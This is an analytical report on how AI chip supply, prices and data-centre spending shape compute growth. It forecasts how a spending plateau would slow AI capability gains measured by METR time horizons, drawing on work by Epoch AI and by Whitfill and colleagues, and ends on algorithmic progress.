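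TSMC relies more on rationing. It may raise the price of advanced wafers by only 5–10% in 2027, although customers who want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25% extra. A company that TSMC turns away can't spend the money on those chips, so rationing, unlike higher prices, holds down capex as well as compute.

High profits should eventually bring more supply, but manufacturers have reason to be careful. If AI demand collapsed after they expanded, they would be left with idle factories, as TSMC was when pandemic-era technology spending fell. Customers are now signing supply contracts of three to five years, which make expansion safer for manufacturers but commit customers to paying even if their plans change.

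Compute is still growing quickly despite shortages. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Better chips have so far more than made up for higher prices.

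If spending stopped growing, some of these price increases would probably reverse as new factories opened and buyers competed less. Investors already seem to expect this. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. UBS estimates that memory accounts for 37% of AI capex in 2026. If so, halving its price would free about 18% of the budget for more equipment, and a constant budget could buy more compute even if chips didn't improve.

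## How much computing power grows when spending stops growing

If data-centre spending levelled off, the world's computing power would still grow, because companies would add each year's new chips to those already running and each dollar would buy more compute than it did the year before.

Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If yearly purchases grow 2.5-fold each year through 2026, they will total about 30 million in 2026. The table assumes that spending then stays constant while price-performance improves by 30% a year. It does not account for installation time or the retirement of old chips.

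| Million H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought during the year | 30 | 39 | 51 | 66 | 86 |
| Installed base at the end of the year | 50 | 89 | 140 | 206 | 291 |
| Growth of the base over the year | 2.5× | 1.78× | 1.57× | 1.47× | 1.42× |

In 2027 the same budget buys 39 million, which adds 78% to a base of 50 million. The percentage then falls every year because the base grows faster than purchases do, and it approaches 30%, the rate at which price-performance improves. Even if chips stopped improving, buying 30 million a year would make the base 3.4 times as large by 2030.

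Compute would still grow much more slowly than it does now. If purchases had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the base would have passed 291 million before the end of 2028 and reached almost 2 billion in 2030. With constant spending, the base therefore takes four years to reach the size it would have reached in two on the old trend. The table counts from the year spending stops rising. Because of lead times, that could be a year or two after companies stop raising their spending plans.

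### How fast price-performance improves

The 30% rate comes from Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). Epoch AI's newer estimate, published in August 2026, is 49%, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more. The 49% is adjusted for inflation. In ordinary dollars, which companies use to set their budgets, the rate is 45%.

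A longer comparison, over nine years, gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, an improvement of about 49% a year. This rate also fits the growth in purchases better than 30% does. If spending grows 70% a year, the computing power bought each year grows 2.5-fold at the 49% rate, but only 2.2-fold at 30%.

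But the improvement is uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300. A company whose budget stopped growing just before a new generation of chips arrived would gain much more computing power in the first year than one whose budget stopped growing just after.

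The limits of Epoch AI's price data are also a reason to keep 30% as a cautious case. The data ends in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. It covers only the chips, not servers or buildings, and measures theoretical peak performance rather than performance in use.

A levelling-off in spending could also bring a one-off gain in computing power per dollar. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If weaker demand forced Nvidia to accept a smaller margin, buyers would get more chips for the same money.

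### If spending grows slowly or falls

The next table repeats the calculation for spending that grows by 15% a year and for spending that falls by 10% a year, at both rates of improvement. The growth rate is close to the 12% that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2028, and the fall matches what Capital Economics expects that year, but the table assumes that each lasts four years.

| Price-performance | Yearly change in spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth over four years |
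|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% a year | +15% | 1.90× | 1.71× | 1.62× | 1.57× | 8.2× |
| +30% a year | none | 1.78× | 1.57× | 1.47× | 1.42× | 5.8× |
| +30% a year | −10% | 1.70× | 1.48× | 1.38× | 1.32× | 4.6× |
| +49% a year | +15% | 2.03× | 1.87× | 1.80× | 1.76× | 12.0× |
| +49% a year | none | 1.89× | 1.70× | 1.62× | 1.57× | 8.2× |
| +49% a year | −10% | 1.80× | 1.60× | 1.50× | 1.45× | 6.3× |

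On the old trend, the base would grow 39-fold over the same four years. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the end of 70% growth in spending. Whether spending then rises slightly, stays constant or falls slightly matters much less. The rate of chip improvement matters about as much as the budget: constant spending with 49% improvement gives the same result as 15% growth in spending with 30% improvement.

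On the falling path, companies still buy more compute each year than the year before, because chips improve faster than budgets shrink. Yearly purchases of compute would decline only if spending fell by more than 23% a year at the lower rate of chip improvement, or by more than 33% at the higher rate. Even then, total installed compute would grow until owners retired more than they bought.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. While purchases are growing 2.5-fold a year, retiring old chips makes little difference to the installed base, because the latest two years of purchases make up 84% of it. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of these estimates, doesn't subtract retired chips.

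Retiring old chips matters more once spending levels off and the average chip gets older. If owners scrapped every chip after three years, the base would grow 4.3-fold over four years with constant spending and 30% improvement, instead of 5.8-fold. If they scrapped chips after six years, it would grow 5.7-fold. Scrapping old chips also frees electricity and space, so an owner can install newer ones without paying for another building.

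### What the measurements show

Growth has already slowed once during the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next chips, Rubin, but had not recorded any revenue from them by the end of July.

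The installed base has grown in line with the arithmetic. It roughly tripled in 2025, while the effect of the 2023 surge was still fading, and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the growth rate of purchases. The current pace is not unusually slow by historical standards, since the total computing power of Nvidia's chips alone has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

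None of this shows a plateau, but a plateau would be visible in these data only some time after it began. This is because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the pauses between chip generations look much like the start of a slowdown.

Peak computing power also leaves out much of what determines how fast AI agents work through long tasks. An agent has to keep a long record of its work available, so its speed depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how quickly data moves in and out of that memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for this kind of work, which it calls agentic inference, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak computing power.

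The estimate uses an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once, where each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight of Nvidia's older H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak performance. The Blackwell generation provides about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only 50% of its peak compute, according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

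A constant budget could therefore buy more useful capacity than the tables suggest, at least for running agents. But much of this gain came from one change of chip generation. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in total capacity should fall towards that rate. The index also predicts only a 2.2-fold gain per chip from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200. In a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput the index predicted.

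### How leading developers can outgrow the industry

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only while its share of that total is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then in operation. The shares below are calculated from the 16 million total.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
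|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's total at that time, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent out some of this compute and use some for their own products. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

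Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, worked out in May 2026 how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Soon afterwards they would need more compute than exists, so their growth would have to fall to the industry's rate.

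The world total now seems to be growing about 2.5-fold a year, which leaves the two companies less time to keep outgrowing it. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year from the end of 2025, their share would double in about a year and a half and reach 80% by late 2028, about when most banks expect spending to slow.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, Epoch AI reported in November. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, so Anthropic has almost caught up.

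OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. It expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If they draw 12 gigawatts, their power use will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. With more efficient chips, OpenAI's compute would grow faster than its power use.

If spending levelled off across the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic could not quadruple their compute each year for long. If they had 20% of the world's compute at that point, they would need about 45% after one year of quadrupling and more than the world's total after two. They could still grow considerably at a slower rate. If their share rose from 20% to 80% over four years of constant spending, their compute would grow 23-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, while the world's grew 5.8-fold.

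Getting to 80% would be expensive, since long contracts tie up much of the world's compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The hourly price of renting a chip had also risen by about 30% in 2026 by the time of You's analysis, and he thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. In a downturn, though, the two companies might be able to take over capacity cheaply from weaker competitors if they could still raise money.

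Once the leading developers' share stopped rising, they could quadruple their compute each year only if the whole industry did. If price-performance improved 49% a year, industry spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. The size of the economy would limit growth that fast even sooner than it would limit 70% growth.

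### How long it would take to repeat this decade's growth

Constant spending seems to limit growth in computing power far more over decades than over four years, because the benefit of adding new chips to a stock of mostly recent ones fades over time.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The site planned for Abilene in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, has about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of about 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from bigger budgets. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene chips and buildings cost an estimated $22–28 billion. If costs kept rising at that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

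If $140 billion is the most any developer can pay, training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. With constant spending after that, they would improve only as fast as price-performance. If price-performance grew 40% a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

The date is very sensitive to the growth rate.

| After 2028 | Growth per year | Second 2,000-fold increase complete |
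|---|---|---|
| Constant spending, price-performance +30% | 1.30× | about 2057 |
| Constant spending, price-performance +40% | 1.40× | about 2050 |
| Constant spending, price-performance +49% | 1.49× | about 2047 |
| Spending +10% a year, price-performance +40% | 1.54× | about 2045 |

The last row is probably more realistic than two decades of constant spending, because economies and the largest companies grow. The biggest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, while Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. A supply-side calculation also gives 2045, assuming that chip production grows by 30% a year and performance per chip by 20%, which makes compute grow 1.56-fold a year.

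Lower profit margins for chipmakers would increase affordable computing power only once. If they cut the cost of a training system by as much as 60%, a developer could buy 2.5 times as much compute for the same money. If compute per dollar improves by 40% a year, it would reach the same level in less than three years without the cut in margins.

The date could also be much later than 2050. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips stops growing, price-performance might improve more slowly than assumed in these calculations. If it improved by only 20% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2070. Sales of phones and other electronics also pay for some of this research, and discoveries made during the boom will take years to reach production, so the slowdown might not appear until well into the 2030s.

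Actual growth is unlikely to follow any of these smooth paths. A crash around 2030 could bankrupt some of the largest buyers, and spending might then grow quickly again from a lower level. All of the dates also assume that AI doesn't earn enough to justify training systems that cost more than $140 billion. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 makes that assumption less safe than it once was.

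## How slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities

If spending stayed constant, the world's compute would still be growing about 1.42-fold a year by the fourth year, compared with 2.5-fold now. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities, starting from two trends. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that the time horizon of the best models at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and his co-authors argue that the growth in compute drove the growth in time horizon, so halving the growth in compute would also halve the growth in time horizon.

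### The model

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon at a 50% success rate |
| C | Compute used to train the model |
| E | Compute used for experiments |
| A | Factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute |
| F | Function that turns effective compute into a time horizon |
| ε | Percentage rise in Y when C rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same |
| λ | How strongly extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress |
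| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve |
| g | Growth rate of the quantity written after it |

The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C:

Y = F(A × C)

Effective compute grows at the combined rate of its two parts, and ε converts that rate into growth in the time horizon:

g(Y) = ε × (g(C) + g(A))

These growth rates are logarithmic, so they can be added. Halving a rate of 3.3-fold a year gives 1.8-fold a year and makes the doubling time twice as long.

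The next step explains where better algorithms come from. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise this rate. Better algorithms lower it, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. If experiments grow steadily, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and then it settles at a constant rate:

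g(A) = (λ ÷ β) × g(E)

At recent rates of compute growth, algorithms get halfway to this steady rate within months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate, g, and the equations combine into the main result:

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute as long as ε stays constant. If the other quantities were roughly constant in the past, ε must have been too, but it could change.

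The most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, slower compute growth reduces both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. An earlier estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI is about 0.95, which implies that nearly half of the growth in time horizon comes from algorithms. If algorithms improved at the same rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by only about a quarter.

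The assumption that final training runs and experiments keep constant shares of research compute matters less. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a developer with a constant total budget for research compute raised that share to 40% and cut experiments to match, the model implies that the time horizon of its AI systems would be a little under 60% longer. That is about five months of progress at the old pace, and the developer could hardly make the same gain again.

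### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so A stays fixed. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. The team ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

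A single slope fitted to the 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks (the shared-slope R²). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of data, which left the largest ones with too little. Replacing each model's actual compute with the amount that an ideally balanced training run would have needed raised the R² to 94.9%.

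The slope gives an ε of about 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Together with the 0.95 estimate for λ ÷ β, this implies that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. That is close to OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

This evidence is useful but narrow. It covers only two families, neither of which was at the frontier in 2026, and it tests only how the time horizon responds to training compute. Because algorithms are fixed within each family, it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the more doubtful part of the model.

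### Forecasts and delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. At 50% reliability, the best models would then first complete one-week tasks about two years later than on the past trend, and one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would be delayed by seven years.

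A slowdown in compute growth delays harder tasks more, as the worked example in the table shows. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the past, so if compute grows 1.42-fold a year, time horizon should grow at about that rate too, doubling every 24 months instead of every seven. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, keeps the seven-month doubling for two years and then switches to 24 months. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

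| Length of task | Old trend continues | Slowdown from April 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | spring 2028 | spring 2028 | none |
| One working year | spring 2030 | spring 2035 | 5 years |
| Ten working years | spring 2032 | late 2041 | nearly 10 years |

A tenfold increase in task length takes about two years before the slowdown and about six and a half years after it, so the delay depends on how much of the increase remains when compute growth slows. Requiring higher reliability makes the delay longer. A model's time horizon at 80% reliability is shorter than at 50%, so it needs more doublings to reach any given length, and more of them come after 2028.

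The 24-month figure uses growth in the whole world's compute, but the model describes a single developer. If the leading developers took a larger share of the world's compute and their own grew 23-fold over four years of constant spending, the time horizon of their AI systems would double about every 11 months. That could reduce the slowdown for several years, but only for developers that could pay for the larger share.

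Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute rises, the curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven, because each further doubling of the time horizon needs more compute than the last. If returns increased with scale, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

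Including human researchers in the calculation slightly reduces the estimated slowdown. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The effect is small, even though labour has two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute and people can't replace the compute in the training run itself. But the calculation covers only human labour, and AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster.

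### What has changed since the forecast

OpenAI now plans to spend far more than the forecast projected. The forecast took its projection from a September 2025 article in The Information, *OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem*. By late 2026, the company had committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, though the two sums may not cover the same costs or years.

If the $750 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with about $50 billion in 2026, spending has to grow by an average of 57% a year. With price-performance improving by 45% a year in ordinary dollars, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, and the doubling time in the model would be about ten months. That is longer than seven months, but the slowdown is much milder than in the example above. This spending depends on OpenAI earning or raising the money.

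METR's measured trend also changed when the organisation expanded its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
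|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of tasks explains part of this change. On the revised set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But progress had clearly sped up on the original tasks too.

In early 2026 the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in the spring. That put the model about half a year ahead of the trend.

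METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because the test set contains too few tasks that the best models fail. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, ran from under three hours to over twelve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. If compute growth slowed now, METR's chart might not show the effect on the best models until METR builds harder tasks.

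### Whether the model fits the evidence from 2026

In the model, faster growth in compute would account for only about 30% of the recent speed-up. OpenAI's total compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace the model predicts a doubling time of about six months, while METR's revised figure since 2023 is just over four months. The comparison is rough because the 17-fold figure includes compute that OpenAI used to serve customers.

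A broader measure shows a similar change of pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from about 40 benchmarks in different fields into one number. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and three other measures, then compared how well each curve predicted later results. For the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

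The index had not slowed by July 2026, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Results from inside Anthropic suggest that progress even sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data, including results for unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

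METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this share is very uncertain. A model in which compute alone drives progress cannot explain such a result.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

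One event in 2026 fits the model better. Mythos Preview brought about six months' worth of progress on Anthropic's index in three months, and Wiblin reports a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model) as its predecessors. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd also thought an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump. On this reading, the larger training run produced a one-time gain in capabilities but no lasting increase in the pace of progress.

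Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models has since weakened that explanation. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the later internal models continue on a steeper trend.

No leading developer's compute growth has slowed yet, so none of this evidence tests the effect of such a slowdown. The closest case is the slower growth in chip sales after 2023. Capabilities improved faster over the same period, but the leading developers' compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year.

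The Anthropic result does show that factors other than compute affect the pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes that it rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because extra research labour roughly doubled the pace without faster compute growth. He still thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later. A laboratory that speeds up with more labour could also slow down with less compute.

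If compute growth did fall to 1.42-fold a year, the doubling time would be shorter than 24 months if calculated from the recent trend. OpenAI's compute has recently grown 4.1-fold a year, about four times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so METR's recent doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 17 months. This still assumes that all progress is proportional to compute. If half of the recent pace came from sources that don't depend on compute, the doubling time would be about seven months.

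### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from two techniques that use compute differently from a traditional training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. With longer reasoning, a finished model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains in mathematics and science had come largely without bigger training runs.

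Reinforcement learning may not keep AI improving at the same pace if compute grows slowly, because the model needs compute to generate the attempts it learns from. The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started as a small part of the budget. If it took 1% of a developer's training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, its share would reach 3% after one year, 9% after two, 28% after three and 84% after four. After that it could grow only as fast as the total.

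For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Anthropic's results had shown no such slowdown by October 2026. The paper could still be right about the limit even if its date was wrong, because AI's growing role in research may have hidden the effect.

Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on the WeirdML benchmark, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but Epoch had little data from before reasoning models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far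 more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If useful work requires a longer benchmark time horizon than the raw figures alone would indicate, more of the remaining progress would come after compute growth slows, so it would take longer.

Developers pay for training once, but for the compute used in reasoning each time someone uses a model. Whitfill and colleagues leave reasoning compute out of their analysis, so it doesn't capture how longer reasoning could raise the time horizon even if research compute stayed constant.

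Letting models think for longer appears affordable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that on METR's tasks the cost of using AI had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human worker as the tasks got longer, according to Wiblin. A company could therefore let a model think about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. However, that margin can be used up only once, and extra thinking helps less the longer a model spends on a problem. Total compute would also limit how many such tasks could run at once. Slow growth in compute might therefore restrict how widely people can use the most capable systems before it restricts what those systems can do on one important problem.

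### By about 2030 or much later

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has argued that if AI systems capable of transforming the economy don't arrive by around 2030, they may take much longer. Compute, money and research staff have all been growing far faster than the economy, and none can do so for long. AI therefore advances more in each year of the boom than it will in a year afterwards, and is more likely to reach any given level of capability while the boom lasts.

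Wiblin makes a similar argument based on chip supply. AI companies have increased their compute partly by taking over production that used to go into phones, computers and games consoles. By 2030 they could be using a very large fraction of the world's chips and memory, and would then have to wait for the chip industry to expand. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

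Whitfill's model can be used to roughly estimate how much slower growth would change the odds of transformative AI. Suppose the time horizon that transformative AI needs is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range above today's. The chance of reaching it in a given year is then proportional to the number of times AI's time horizon doubles that year. If the doubling time lengthened from seven months to 24, the yearly chance would fall by about 70%, for example from 20% to about 6%.

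The argument is fairly strong as a claim about probability, but 2030 is not a firm deadline. Most banks expect spending to slow in 2028, and the leading developers may become unable to increase their share of the world's compute at about the same time. But if AI revenue kept doubling, it would support more investment and could push the slowdown past 2030. A developer close to the threshold when its compute growth slowed might also need only a few more years to reach it, since compute keeps growing even if spending doesn't.

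A different objection is that more compute may not produce the missing abilities at all. Wiblin lists several that current methods train poorly, such as learning from few examples, original research insight, and open-ended work where success takes months to judge. He reports that AI managers kept a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco running but lost money at both. If such abilities depend on a new idea, the boom gives researchers more chances to find and test it, but they could still find it in the 2030s with compute growing much more slowly. The odds would then drop less after 2030 than they do in the model.

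AI could instead take over enough research to keep progress fast after compute growth slows. The model excludes this by assumption, but the results from Anthropic make that assumption much harder to defend than it was in 2025.

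## Whether better algorithms and automated research could make up for less compute growth

Slower compute growth would matter less if researchers found methods that need less compute, or if AI systems did enough of the research to speed up the discovery of such methods. Developers already benefit from both. Whether these gains could keep AI improving at today's pace after spending levels off depends mostly on how much compute the research needs.

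### Cheaper AI and better AI

A new method can lower the cost of something AI already does or let the best model do something new. These effects need separate measurements because the cost of existing abilities can fall very fast while the best models improve slowly.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

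The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Part of the 13-fold fall may therefore come from shrinking profit margins, and part comes from cheaper chips. Developers can also copy an ability cheaply by training small models on the output of a large one, but someone has to build the large model first. Lower margins, cheaper chips and copying reduce the price of existing abilities but don't raise the best score.

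*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It then estimates how much of this fall comes from better algorithms by looking only at open models, where competition among the many companies that can sell them limits the effect of changing profit margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

Cheaper AI indirectly helps developers improve their best models. A developer that can serve the same customers with fewer chips can use the rest for research and run more AI agents as research assistants. But lower prices also bring in more customers, whose use may take up the freed chips.

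### How fast algorithms have improved

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted an equation relating a model's error to its size, the amount of training text and the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or about 5-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

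That estimate covers only the initial training on text, not reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and his co-authors reached a similar figure, about 3.5-fold a year, by a different method. They used the Llama and Qwen results to work out how much of the growth in time horizon came from extra training compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

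Some of the most important methods for improving training efficiency save a different proportion of compute depending on the size of the training run. A threefold gain in efficiency therefore doesn't necessarily make the largest run equivalent to one using three times as much compute, although it is usually interpreted that way.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gains. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions described in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold.

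The team then trained models of several sizes and found that much of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating this trend to the largest runs brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the transformer.

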